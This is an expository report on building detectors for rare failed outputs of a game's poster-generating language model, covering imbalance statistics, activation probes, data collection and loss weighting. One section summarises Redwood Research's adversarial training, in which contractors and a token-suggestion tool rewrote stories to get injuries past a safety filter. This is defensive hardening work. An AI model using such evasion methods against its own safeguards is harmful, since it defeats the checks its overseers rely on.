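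The problem is more serious for a probe with 2,048 activations and 17 failures, because with so many features some boundary almost certainly separates the failures from the successes perfectly. Logistic regression then has no finite solution, so the weights can grow without limit and the probabilities approach 0 and 1. A penalty on large weights prevents this. Statistical Horizons' *logistic regression for rare events* suggests there is a case for always using one form of penalty, since it takes almost no extra computing time. Even with a penalty, 17 failures provide little information about which of the 2,048 activations matter.

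### What depends on the share of failures

If a logistic regression model has the right form, changing the proportion of failures in a large training set changes only the constant term, not the weights. King and Zeng describe a correction based on this. A developer who trains on equal numbers of failures and good outputs, when the true failure rate is 6%, can subtract ln(0.94/0.06) = 2.75 from the constant to get realistic probabilities without changing the ranking of the outputs.

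Low probabilities become a problem when the developer uses a threshold of 0.5, the default in much classification software. At a failure rate of 6%, the prior odds against failure are nearly 16 to 1, so only very strong evidence of failure can raise an output's probability to 0.5. The next table gives the recall of two ideal detectors at this threshold. It assumes perfectly accurate probabilities and one normally distributed feature with the same spread in failed and successful outputs.

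| AUROC | Recall if 50% of outputs fail | Recall if 6% fail | Recall if 2% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 69% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 0.92 | 84% | 35% | 17% |

Each detector ranks outputs equally well in all three columns, so lowering the threshold would make both useful without retraining. Too high a threshold may also partly explain why the first detector Chen and colleagues trained caught only 8.3% of bad quiz questions, even though it had more than enough examples.

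#### Loss and batches

*From Imbalance to Evidence* (2026) notes that the common class dominates a neural network's training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the network can achieve a low loss just by favouring that class. If 6% of outputs fail, predicting a 6% chance of failure for every output gives a loss of 0.23 under the usual logarithmic loss. On balanced data, the equivalent guess of 50% gives 0.69. A developer who sees the loss drop from 0.69 to 0.23 might think the detector is learning to recognise failures, when it has learned only that they are rare.

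Encoders and adapters usually learn from small batches of examples and adjust their weights after each one. If the developer draws batches of B outputs at random, the probability that a batch contains no failures is

(1 − π)^B

At a 2% failure rate, 52% of batches of 32 examples would contain no failures. At a 6% rate, 14% would contain none, or 61% with batches of 8, which a developer with little memory might have to use. A batch without failures can only push the detector's failure scores down. The occasional failure then pushes them up sharply, so the weights move unevenly and depend heavily on the few failures in recent batches. Logistic regression avoids this problem if it uses the whole training set at every step, as most software for small datasets does.

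There is evidence that imbalance itself harms neural networks. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017) tested image classifiers and found that repeating examples of the rare classes until all classes were the same size improved performance in almost every case. Copies contain no new information, so the improvement must have come from the balance. These networks still performed worse than one trained on the full, balanced dataset, presumably because copies cannot replace the missing examples. The result for support vector machines therefore applies only partly to encoders and adapters, which may need some of the adjustments to sampling or loss described in a later section.

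### Several kinds of failure

The 17 training failures are probably not all of the same kind. Some posters leave out a fact, some invent one, and others miss the angle. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) observes that rare classes often consist of small subgroups, which leaves even fewer examples of each. It also notes that a very high imbalance does little harm if the classes are well separated and well represented in training. With four kinds of failure, the detector would have only about four examples of each, which is too few to represent them well.

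Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, showed why this is especially awkward for logistic regression. Under mild conditions, as the number of good outputs grows and the number of failures stays fixed, the weights come to depend on the failures only through their average. If the features of good outputs follow a normal distribution, the weights approach

w = Σ⁻¹(x̄ − μ)

where x̄ is the average feature vector of the failures, μ is that of the good outputs and Σ describes how features vary together among the good outputs. Owen tested the idea on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active. Replacing all 608 with a single point at their average gave a model whose scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with the original ones.

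An average can hide two distinct groups. Suppose half of the failed posters contain invented crimes and have unusually low token probabilities, while the other half are strings of clichés with unusually high ones. If the two groups are equally far below and above the good posters, the average token probability of the failures matches that of the good posters. The weight for token probability would then be close to zero, and the detector would miss both groups. Owen suggests fitting a separate logistic regression to each cluster of rare cases. That would solve this problem, but each detector would have only eight or nine failures to learn from.

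#### Errors that repeat

Having few failures to learn from is less of a problem if a generator keeps making the same few mistakes. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, found that models often do. They sampled outputs from five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four tasks: writing TypeScript programs, writing functions in a compiler language called MLIR, designing molecules, and summarising conversations without revealing private data. An automatic check identified the failures. A larger language model then read examples of failures and good outputs and wrote short Python rules to recognise the failures.

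For one model writing MLIR, 20 rules caught 74.2% of the failures, and the three most active rules caught 51.7%. One rule that looked for three non-existent operations caught 35% by itself. On the summaries, which are the closest of these tasks to posters, the top three rules caught between 32% and 76% of failures, depending on the model. Many of these failures were phrases such as "approved by John".

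A detector can learn the common forms of failure from a small sample because they repeat, but it learns less about the rarer ones. In a sample of 17 failures, a form that makes up a fifth of all failures has an 88% chance of appearing at least twice, while one that makes up a twentieth has a 42% chance of not appearing at all. The mix of failures can also change once the most common form is gone. After the first set of rules for one TypeScript model, the most frequent type of error fell from 260 to 7 in 500 outputs, while another rose from 23 to 51.

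The forms that failures take are often specific to a model. On average, MLIR rules caught 69% of failures by the model they came from but only 24% of those by other models. For summaries, the figures were 83% and 68%, since every model tended to leak names. A developer who plans to train on failures from another generator should therefore check that the two generators make similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also had one case much like the 8-bit poster model. Gemma 3 12B wrote valid TypeScript 95% of the time, leaving only 25 failures in 500 outputs. The rules learned from those failures caught 4% of the model's errors. This single case suggests that a detector can fail with around 20 examples even when the model repeats its errors. Failed posters may be even harder to detect, because an unconvincing angle can't be recognized by a particular string of characters the way a non-existent operation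 can.

### Many outputs from one input

A detector learns less from repeated failures on the same input than from the same number of failures on different inputs. In the experiment by Munk and colleagues with 100 posters for each of 50 inputs, the 8-bit version failed about 7% of the time on the median input, at least 23% of the time on a quarter of the inputs, and around 61% or more on the hardest twentieth. Two posters from the same input are therefore much more likely to both pass or both fail than two from different inputs.

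A standard formula from survey statistics converts such clustered data into an equivalent number of independent observations:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of outputs per input and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two outputs from the same input. The spread of pass rates in the poster study suggests that ρ is very roughly 0.25. At that value, the 5,000 posters give about as precise an estimate of the overall failure rate as 194 posters from 194 different inputs. Generating 1,000 posters per input instead of 100 would raise this equivalent number only to 199. Spreading the original 5,000 over 500 inputs, ten posters each, would raise it to about 1,540.

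The formula is for estimating a failure rate, so it gives only a rough idea of how much a detector can learn. A detector may also just learn the names of the characters in the hardest inputs. But an input that produces 79 failures also produces 21 good posters about the same character. The good posters help because the name appears in both groups, so the detector has to find some other difference between them. An input that always fails would not provide this comparison.

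### Can a handful of failures be enough?

The evidence so far suggests that 17 failures are too few for anything but a very simple detector. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, first presented at a 2025 workshop. They trained probes on two tasks, using between 1 and 150 examples of the rare class. One task was to recognise spam in emails from the company Enron, using the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The other was to recognise dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it believes.

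For each number of rare examples, the experiments compared balanced training with training on a much larger number of common examples (1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers). They used several kinds of probe, including linear ones, and each experiment was repeated with ten random splits. The table shows how much the extra common examples changed the average results of the five best probes. Recall is measured at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The text messages test whether probes trained on emails can recognise a different kind of spam.

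| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 rare examples | Recall, 1–10 | AUROC, 50–150 rare examples | Recall, 50–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK answers | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra common examples clearly helped when there were at most ten rare ones, though the benefit didn't carry over reliably to text messages. This fits the formula for the standard error. With five examples in each group, the error is 0.63, and adding 1,745 good outputs reduces it to 0.45. With 100 in each group, the error is only 0.14, so there is less to gain. The linear probes also gave rare examples more weight in training, which kept the common ones from dominating the loss. So a developer with 17 failures is better off keeping the good outputs than discarding most of them to balance the data.

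A probe can learn from so few examples because the language model has already done most of the learning. A model trained on a lot of spam probably represents it distinctly in its activations, and the probe only has to find that representation. Probes on larger models generally needed fewer examples, although the trend was uneven. DefameLM is near the small end of the range tested.

The tasks were also favourable. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is a fairly simple concept for modern models. They removed emails that Gemma misclassified, and used only MASK questions that Llama could answer correctly. These filters make sense for a study of dishonesty, where the model can give the right answer but gives a false one. But a poster generator that leaves out a fact may have no internal sign of its mistake. The tool-call probes in the study by Yeats and colleagues suggest that activations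 reveal some ordinary errors, but those probes had up to about 105 failures to learn from.

The test sets were half rare examples and half common ones. This doesn't distort AUROC or recall, but precision would be lower in use. A probe with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would have 99% precision on such a test set but only 62% if 2% of generations failed. Averages over ten splits also hide how much the results depend on which failures are used for training. A developer has only one set of failures, and a probe trained on three typical failures will be much better than one trained on three unusual ones.

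The study justifies trying a probe before spending weeks on labelling, but I would not take it as evidence that five failures are enough for the poster game.

### Using a learning curve to decide whether to collect more

A developer can find out whether more failures would help by plotting a learning curve, which shows performance against the number of training failures. The developer keeps the good outputs and the test data fixed, then trains the detector on random subsets of, say, 4, 8 and 16 failures. Each size needs perhaps 20 different subsets, because the result from a single subset of four would be mostly luck. Selecting whole inputs instead of individual outputs is best, because the curve then shows how much new cases would help.

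Suppose the average AUROC is 0.68 with 4 failures, 0.74 with 8 and 0.78 with 16. More failures should still help, but each doubling adds less than the one before. The next doubling might add 0.02 or 0.03. At the 8-bit version's failure rate, it would require judging nearly 300 more posters, and the doubling after that would require almost 600 more.

If the curve is flat, the developer should also look at performance on the training data. Poor performance on both the training and test data suggests that the features lack the necessary information, as when a text-only detector looks for missing facts. Collecting more failures would then be a waste of effort, and a different signal would help more. If the detector is nearly perfect on the training data and much worse on the test data, it is memorising the training examples. It then needs fewer features, a stronger penalty or many more failures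 than the curve covers.

A flat curve can also mean that the detector has learned the common kinds of failure but has had too few examples of the others. Measuring recall separately for each kind would reveal this. Another sign is a wide spread in results between subsets of the same size, because it means that the result depends on which failures each subset contains. In either case, the developer should look for new kinds of failure, since another hundred examples of the most common kind would add little.

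A second curve shows whether labelling more good outputs is worthwhile, by varying their number while the failures stay fixed. With sixteen good outputs for every failure, this curve will probably be flat.

Both curves need enough test failures to be readable. With four, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.8 is about 0.14, which is larger than the rise from 0.68 to 0.78. Cross-validation rotates the test set to include each of the 21 failures in turn, which reduces the standard error to about 0.06. That is small enough to reveal a steep curve, but too large to distinguish a gentle rise from a flat line.

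## Collecting and creating more failures

If the learning curve is still rising, the developer needs more failures. The safest source is the generator itself, running exactly as it does in the product. Raising the temperature, using a weaker model or deliberately damaging texts yields more failures for the same effort, but these failures look less like the ones users will see, and the detector may learn to recognise how they were produced instead of the failure itself.

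### More outputs from the same generator

The simplest method is to run the generator on new inputs, with the product's settings, and label the results. Generation is fast. On a gaming PC, Munk and colleagues measured about one second per poster for the 8-bit version, so 10,000 posters would take less than three hours and include about 600 failures. Finding those failures would take 70,000 verdicts from the judge, one per criterion for each poster, and people would still have to check the results.

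Munk and colleagues built their inputs with a program that picked details such as a character's country and faction from lists, with earlier choices limiting later ones. A language model wrote the descriptions. The same program could produce thousands more inputs, but they would reflect the developers' idea of how people play. The game is meant to turn a player's own habits, such as cancelling building projects, into damaging facts. If the program rarely produces such facts, the detector will be trained on few posters about them, so recordings of test players would be a better source. The developer should also avoid the 1,440 inputs used to train the generator, because it was trained on a good poster for each and may fail on them less often.

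### Inputs that have failed before

An input that has produced one failure is likely to produce others. In terms of the failure rate π and the same-input correlation ρ from the previous section, the chance that a second output fails when the first did is

π + ρ(1 − π)

With a failure rate of 6% and a ρ of roughly 0.25 in the poster data, this comes to about 30%. Another 100 posters from inputs that have failed once would contain about 30 failures, compared with 6 in a random sample.

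Failures collected from hard inputs are real, but their mix differs from what players will see. Hard inputs may fail for reasons specific to them, such as two facts being difficult to combine in one joke. Players will also see occasional failures on the many easy inputs, and this method collects few of those. The developer can reduce the mismatch by taking only about five posters from each input and keeping the good ones as well as the failures.

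### Searching for likely failures

A rough detector can help choose which outputs to label. The developer trains it on the failures found so far, uses it to score a large pool of unlabelled outputs, labels the highest-scoring ones and then retrains it. Suppose the detector has an AUROC of 0.8, with normally distributed scores, and the pool contains 8,000 posters. The 400 highest-scoring posters would include about 130 failures, while a random 400 would include about 24.

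The first round may do much worse. The blog post *active learning for positive examples* (2013) warns that a classifier trained on very few examples can rank cases so badly that reversing its predictions would improve them. It makes sense to label a small batch first and check that it contains more failures than a random one.

Active learning uses a model to select examples for people to label, often those with the least certain predictions. This tends to find more of the rare class than random sampling does, and *Learning on the Border* presents it as a solution to class imbalance. But according to *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020), it balances the classes only when the imbalance is moderate. Under extreme imbalance, the labelling budget can run out before any rare examples are found. A generator that fails 6% of the time is closer to the moderate case.

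Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, compared active learning with asking people to search for examples of each class. Advertisers wanted to keep their ads off pages with content such as pornography or hate speech, which are a tiny share of the web. On six datasets, with roughly 20 to 200 ordinary texts for each rare one, searching improved the classifier much faster than active learning. At an imbalance of 10,000 to 1, neither random sampling nor active learning could reliably find any rare examples in 10,000 labels.

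A simple case in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) helps show why one known failure can be so valuable. Suppose each output has a position between 0 and 1, and all the failures lie in an unknown interval that covers a hundredth of that range. Finding the first failure takes around 100 labels. The developer then needs only a handful of labels to find each end of the interval, by repeatedly testing the midpoint between a known failure and a known pass.

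Real failures usually form several groups, and a detector trained on only one may never help anyone find the others. On a set of newsgroup messages, Attenberg and Provost saw active learning improve quickly, stall for a long time and then improve again. The model had classified some of the rare messages as ordinary so confidently that it selected them only after it had run out of uncertain ones. Similarly, a detector trained on posters with missing facts could give low scores to posters with invented facts.

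People can search for failures that the model misses, although this takes longer. On the newsgroup data, searching and active learning were about equally efficient when finding an example cost eight times as much as labelling one. In their commercial work, Attenberg and Provost could find several hundred rare pages at about twice the cost of labelling. They got the best results by starting with searches and switching to active learning when progress slowed.

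Attenberg and Provost's experiments probably don't show all the weaknesses of searching, because they simulated it by drawing at random from examples already labelled as rare, whereas a real person finds the failures that come to mind. Keyword filters are narrower still, and the researchers warn that these filters bias the test data as well as the training data. If the developer finds every failed poster by looking for modern words, the detector may get an excellent test result while missing every other kind of failure.

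### A higher temperature

Language models choose each token at random, and the temperature T controls how often they choose unlikely ones. If token *i* has the raw score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Munk and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.75 after a preliminary inspection. They wanted enough variation for retries to succeed, but not so much that the posters became incoherent. A higher temperature should produce more failures without taking longer.

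Raising the temperature would create some failures that the product cannot produce. Munk and colleagues limited the model to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Suppose two candidate tokens have raw scores that differ by 3. At a temperature of 0.75, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 98%, so the limit excludes the other. At 1.5, it has only 88%, so the model will sometimes choose the lower-scoring token.

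If all the failures come from a high temperature and all the good outputs from the normal one, a detector that uses token probabilities can separate them just by recognising the temperature. The developer therefore needs good and bad examples from each temperature. If the product raises the temperature when it retries, failures at that higher temperature occur in real use and belong in the training data.

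### Weaker versions of the generator

The 4-bit poster model fails 22% of the time, so collecting 500 failures would take about 2,300 posters instead of 8,600. Each poster takes only 0.7 seconds to generate. Other developers could use a smaller model or an earlier training checkpoint.

The main worry is that a weaker version of a model fails in different ways from a stronger one. Across all 50 inputs that Munk and colleagues sampled repeatedly, the difficulty rankings for the 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit versions were similar, with rank correlations above 0.82. On the 21 hardest inputs, the 8-bit and 16-bit rankings were still similar, with a correlation of 0.84, but the 4-bit ranking had a correlation of only 0.30 with the 8-bit ranking and 0.40 with the 16-bit one. Munk and colleagues suggest that compression to 4 bits introduces new kinds of failure on the hardest inputs.

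With only 21 inputs, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.15 to 0.65 for the correlation of 0.30, and 0.64 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.84. The correlations also reflect only which inputs cause failures, not what the failures look like, and two versions could make the same mistake on different inputs. Some of the 4-bit errors are probably useful. Munk and colleagues found that GPT-4o had interpreted certain angles ambiguously in the training data, and that compression amplified the resulting errors, so those 4-bit failures would be exaggerated forms of mistakes that the 8-bit version also makes.

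A direct test is to train a detector on 4-bit failures and measure how many 8-bit failures it catches. The result may depend on the task. Kim and colleagues learned rules from one model's failures, and those rules transferred fairly well to other models for summaries but poorly for compiler code.

The training data should include good 4-bit posters too. Otherwise the detector could learn to tell 4-bit posters from 16-bit ones instead of failed posters from good ones, perhaps partly by length, since 4-bit posters average 150 tokens and 16-bit ones 159.

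### Damaging good outputs

The developer can create failures by damaging good outputs, for example by deleting the sentence about the wrecked mission or adding a theft. A program can produce thousands of these in minutes, each already labeled.

Batra, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Building Adaptive Acceptability Classifiers for Neural NLG*, tested how well such data prepare a detector for real failures. The researchers, most of them at Facebook, trained an encoder with about 124 million parameters to judge short texts written from structured data. They made artificial failures in five ways:

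- simple edits by rule, such as omitting, repeating or changing a value
- hiding words and having a general language model fill the gaps
- doing the same with a model fine-tuned on the task's own texts
- adding random noise to the scores by which the generator ranks possible sentences
- training weak generators on a quarter of the data and running them on the rest

The most relevant test used 1,470 real outputs from a system that talks about alarms, of which 102 (6.9%) were failures. These are results from single training runs:

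| Artificial failures in training | Recall on real failures | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by rule | 0% | 0.1% |
| Gaps filled by a general model | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy generation | 0% | 0% |
| Weak generators | 0% | 0% |
| Gaps filled by a fine-tuned model | 24.5% | 0.4% |
| Edits by rule, general gap-filling and noise | 80.3% | 8.7% |
| All five | 62.5% | 34.7% |

Four of the five methods caught nothing on their own, including the ones that most resemble a higher temperature and a weaker model. A combination of three of those four caught 80% of the failures, but nobody could have predicted that without labelled failures from the real system. Validation scores didn't predict real performance either. The winning alarm detector had an AUROC of 0.999 on the validation set but caught about a third of the failures in the real outputs, averaged over three runs.

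Training on artificial failures can still work better than training on a small number of real ones. Batra and colleagues also trained classifiers on their labelled outputs, with about 66 real failures in each training set for a weather system and 82 for the alarm system. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for failures and good outputs. For weather, the classifiers scored 53% when trained on real failures and 80% when trained on artificial ones. For alarms, they scored 61% and 66%. The comparison somewhat favours artificial failures because the researchers used the test results to choose the best artificial mixture, but the gap for weather is too large for that to be the main cause.

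Damaged texts also need checking, because some edits are harmless. Batra and colleagues used a model that predicts whether one text implies another. If the original and the edited text each implied the other, they labelled the edited one good. If the model predicted with high confidence that either implication did not hold, they labelled it a failure. They discarded unclear cases. Checks of this kind raised macro-F1 by 1.4 to 5 points.

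To create examples of missing and invented facts, a developer can change the input and leave the poster as it is. Adding a fact to the input turns a good poster into one that omits a fact, and removing a fact turns it into one that invents something. Because the poster's text isn't edited, it has no awkward transitions that the detector could learn to rely on. These failures are probably too easy to detect, though, since a real failure may mention a fact but garble it.

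Artificial failures work better for detectors that compare the output with its input than for detectors that use token probabilities. A program often inserts a word to which the generator assigns a low probability, whereas the generator's own mistakes are words it selected. Human errors can be just as misleading. For example, students' grammatical mistakes made Challa and colleagues' detector worse.

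#### Failures that are almost right

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Condor*, created more realistic artificial failures by drawing on the way people correct their work. They collected programs submitted to programming competitions and paired each faulty program with a very similar one that passed the tests. They split the differences into separate edits and applied them one at a time. If a repair needs three edits, the versions with one and two edits are new failures, the second closer to correct than the first. The researchers removed duplicates and added the rest to the training data.

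Their detector had 1.3 billion parameters and was also trained to push its internal representations of faulty and correct programs apart. Adding the partly repaired programs raised its F1 for recognising correct programs from 71.2% to 73.4%. The gain looks larger for detecting failures. If half of the test programs were faulty, as the pairing suggests, recall of faulty programs rose from about 65% to 75%, while the false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 28%.

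The method assumes that a partly repaired program is still faulty. Some edits only tidy the code, so a few of these labels are probably wrong. But the mistakes came from people trying to solve the problem. Liang and colleagues criticise another dataset because its makers inserted the bugs deliberately.

The same idea would work for posters that break several criteria. An editor could fix one problem at a time and save each version. Every version except the last would be a failure, and the last would be a good poster with nearly the same wording. This takes several minutes per poster, so it makes most sense when the detector already catches obvious failures but misses subtle ones.

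### People who try to fool the detector

The developer can also pay people to write failures that the detector accepts, and then train the detector on them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this on a large scale. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the filter they built for a language model that continued fan fiction. The model received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The new sentence failed if it introduced an injury or worsened an existing one, and illness and death counted as injuries. The researchers chose this standard because people can apply it easily.

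Injuries were rare, so the researchers selected prompts that were likely to lead to them. For example, they looked for passages where the next sentence contained the word "sliced" and mentioned a weapon but no food. They replaced that sentence with one from the generator, so the generator still produced the failures. About 10% of the resulting snippets contained an injury, compared with 2.4% of unselected ones.

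The detector was a fine-tuned encoder with 304 million parameters. Its first training set had 166,210 labelled snippets, including around 17,000 failures. To reduce the imbalance, the researchers repeated the failures up to five times, a method called upsampling. This seemed to help in a preliminary experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Three rounds of attacks followed, and the researchers retrained the detector after each:

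| Round | Method | Training snippets | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors wrote snippets that the detector scored below 5% | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | GPT-3 paraphrased the snippets from round 1 | 12,514 | 21% |
| 3 | Contractors edited snippets with a special tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The tool highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Attacks need independent labels because more than half of the snippets from the first round, and nearly four-fifths of the paraphrases, contained no injury by the written standard (last column).

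Training on the attacks made the detector harder to fool. The average time contractors needed to find a new miss rose from 20 to 44 minutes by hand and from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool. The remaining misses also seemed less blatant, though a single researcher judged this from ten examples per detector.

The attacks brought no measurable benefit on ordinary outputs. The researchers collected 100,033 unselected snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final detectors each missed 2 of these injuries, with false-alarm rates of 25.5% and 24.5%. Both detectors flagged anything that scored above about 0.18%, an extremely strict threshold. Raters thought the filtered stories were almost as good as the unfiltered ones, so rejecting a quarter of the good outputs was acceptable.

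With only two misses at that threshold, there was hardly any room for improvement. But the researchers also found no meaningful difference between the detectors at looser thresholds, where there were more misses. The attacks may have been too easy to catch at the final threshold, because they only had to score below 5%, nearly 28 times that threshold. The original detector had also learned from thousands of failures. A detector trained on only 17 might gain more, but the experiment doesn't test that.

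At 13 minutes each, 100 attacks would take more than 20 hours, not including the time to check them. That is hard to justify for the poster game, where nobody is trying to get a bad poster past the detector. It could be worthwhile if players can type their own damaging facts and enjoy getting the game to make offensive posters.

### Letting a model write the attacks

Redwood also tried to train a language model to attack the detector by rewarding the model for writing snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. The disagreement was often a false alarm by one classifier rather than a miss by the other, and the snippets became repetitive. Ziegler and colleagues say the underlying difficulty is that the attacking model has no reliable signal of which snippets really contain an injury.

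Later work has used stronger models to supply both examples and labels. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, for instance, trained their Anthropic detectors on synthetic prompts. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) had a program learn which synthetic examples to use. Their classifier decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so the "failures" are the classifier's own mistakes, not bad outputs from a generator.

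Their procedure repeats these steps:

1. A language model writes new examples with an intended label, guided by similar existing ones.
2. The classifier labels them, and the program keeps only those it gets wrong.
3. Three judges check the labels, and the program discards any example on which they don't all agree with the intended label.
4. The program groups the remaining examples by similarity.
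5. A small network chooses which groups to add to the training data.
6. After retraining, the network receives a reward for improvement on validation data, minus penalties for losing accuracy on the original data and for using many examples.

Two ways of finding similar examples each yielded about 30,000 candidates, of which around a fifth passed the checks. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with the result of training on 685,000 synthetic examples not aimed at its weaknesses.

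| Test set | Original classifier | 685,000 untargeted examples | Targeted, without judges or selection | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 88.5% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.6% |
| Adversarial NLI | 75.0% | 77.1% | 78.9% | 81.0% |
| MultiNLI | 54.7% | 57.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the targeted examples, while the judges and the learned selection added one to two points. Small differences may be unreliable, because the paper reports both 84.7% and 90.7% as the SNLI score for a comparison method based on paraphrasing.

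The first four steps are the useful ones for a developer with few failures. A large model could write posters that each break a chosen criterion, and the developer could keep those that the detector passes but several judges mark as failures. Reading a few from each group would show which kinds of failure the detector has not learned to catch. The learned selection needs a validation set with enough failures to measure small improvements, and four test failures are too few. A large model's deliberate mistakes also may not resemble a small model's accidental ones.

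### Spending 1,000 labels

Suppose the developer of the 8-bit poster model can pay people to check 1,000 more posters. If 6% fail, a random sample would contain about 60 failures. A mixed plan should find two to three times as many:

| Step | Source | Labels | Expected failures | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random posters, one per new input | 300 | 18 | Testing and measuring the failure rate |
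| 2 | Highest-scoring posters from a pool of 8,000 | 400 | 80–130 | Training |
| 3 | Five more posters from each of 30 inputs that failed in step 2 | 150 | About 44 | Training |
| 4 | 4-bit posters | 100 | About 22 | Trial training data |
| 5 | Damaged posters | 50 | Most, if the edits work | Checking the automatic labels |

The random sample comes first because it can change the rest of the plan. If people apply the moderate standard from the poster study, under which 20% of 8-bit posters failed, 700 more random labels would yield about 140 failures. The developer could then skip the other steps and avoid their biases. The inputs in this sample must stay out of the training data.

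In step 2, the developer should label about 100 posters at a time and retrain the detector after each batch. The estimate of 130 failures assumes that the detector has an AUROC of 0.8 from the start, which is optimistic after training on 17 failures. To find unfamiliar kinds of failure, the developer should choose perhaps a quarter of each batch in other ways, such as by taking posters that the judge marked as failures but the detector scored low. Failures will be far more common among the posters from steps 2 and 3 than in the game, so the developer can't use their share as the game's failure rate and must correct for the difference in any test on those posters.

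To test whether the 4-bit and damaged posters help, the developer trains one detector with them and one without, then compares the two detectors' recall on real 8-bit failures from steps 2 and 3 at the same false-alarm rate. All posters from the same input stay on the same side of the train/test split. If the 4-bit failures help, the developer can easily collect more. If at least 45 of the 50 damaged posters are true failures, the developer can make several hundred more without checking each one and run the same comparison. If the results are too noisy to show a benefit, it is safer to leave the artificial failures out.

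I would spend none of the 1,000 labels on people trying to fool the detector until it catches most ordinary failures.

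## Resampling, class weights and altered losses

Good outputs will usually outnumber failures in the training data, even after the developer has collected more failures. Machine-learning libraries offer many ways to compensate, and nearly all of them make a detector flag more outputs at the default threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold also does that, without retraining. One of these methods is therefore worth using only if it also makes more failures score above the good outputs.

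### Changing the training data

Random oversampling copies failures, and random undersampling discards good outputs, until the two classes are the sizes the developer wants. With the 8-bit poster model's 17 training failures and 271 good posters, oversampling to equal numbers would repeat each failure about 16 times. Undersampling would keep 17 good posters and discard 254. The standard error of the difference between the two class averages would rise from 0.25 to 0.34, so the detector would learn even less from its few failures. Undersampling makes more sense with 10,000 failures and a million good outputs, where it saves training time and loses little.

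Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, proposed making new failures instead of copying old ones. For a failure with features x, the method picks one of its nearest fellow failures, x′ (usually from the nearest five), and creates

x_new = x + u(x′ − x)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The new point lies on the line between two real failures.

SMOTE works on numeric data, so a developer must first convert each text output into features or an embedding. *Rebalancing with Calibrated Sub-classes (RCS)* (2025) converted spam messages into sentence embeddings with the encoder BERT, then applied a different rebalancing method. SMOTE can't create training examples for an encoder that takes raw text, because a point between two embeddings doesn't correspond to any text.

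Interpolating between failures also works badly when there are several kinds of failure. If only four of the 17 failed posters omit a fact, each has only three others like it, so at least two of its five nearest neighbours failed in some other way. A point halfway between a poster with a missing fact and one with an invented theft would have slightly low coverage and slightly low token probabilities, as many good posters do.

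Another option is to undersample many times and combine the results. EasyEnsemble trains several boosted classifiers, each on all the failures and a different random set of equally many good outputs, then adds up their scores. With 17 good posters in each set, 10 classifiers would use about 48% of the 271 good posters and 50 would use about 96%, so the ensemble discards far fewer of them than a single undersampled detector.

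A balanced random forest does something similar for each decision tree. For every tree, the algorithm draws equal numbers of failures and good outputs, with replacement (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024, *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*). A tree trained on the posters would therefore see only about 11 of the 17 failures, some more than once. Both methods average out the effect of which good posters each member happens to receive, but they can't do the same for the failures, because these always come from the same 17.

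### Changing the loss

Class-weighted cross-entropy leaves the data alone and makes mistakes on failures count for more:

L = −(1/N) Σ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the detector gives to the correct label of example i. Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026), in *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*, use a common weight, N/(K·n_c), where K is the number of classes and n_c is the number of examples in the class. For the posters, this gives 8.5 for each failure and 0.53 for each good output. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) describes a version that changes only the rare class's weight, setting it to the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones, or 15.9 for the posters. The ratio between the class weights is the same in both versions, but the second makes the total loss larger, so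 a penalty on large model weights has relatively less influence.

The effect of weighting is easiest to see in a detector that gives every output the same probability p. During training, each failure pushes p up in proportion to 1 − p, and each good output pushes it down in proportion to p. With 17 failures and 271 good outputs, these pushes cancel at p = 17/288, or 5.9%. If each failure counts 15.9 times, they cancel at 50%.

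For a model that uses the whole training set at every step, giving each failure a weight of 16 is the same as including 16 copies of it. The two methods differ when an encoder trains on small batches, many of which contain no failures. Weighting doesn't change how many batches contain a failure, and it makes the gradient from each failure 16 times larger. Oversampling failures until they equal the successes in number puts at least one failure in more than 99% of batches of eight, so training should be smoother.

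Neither method adds information. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026), which classified words in fiction, gave its rarest category a weight of 42 and its most common 0.28, but warns that weighting cannot make up for a basic shortage of data.

Focal loss reduces the influence of examples that the detector already gets right:

L = −α(1 − p_t)^γ log p_t

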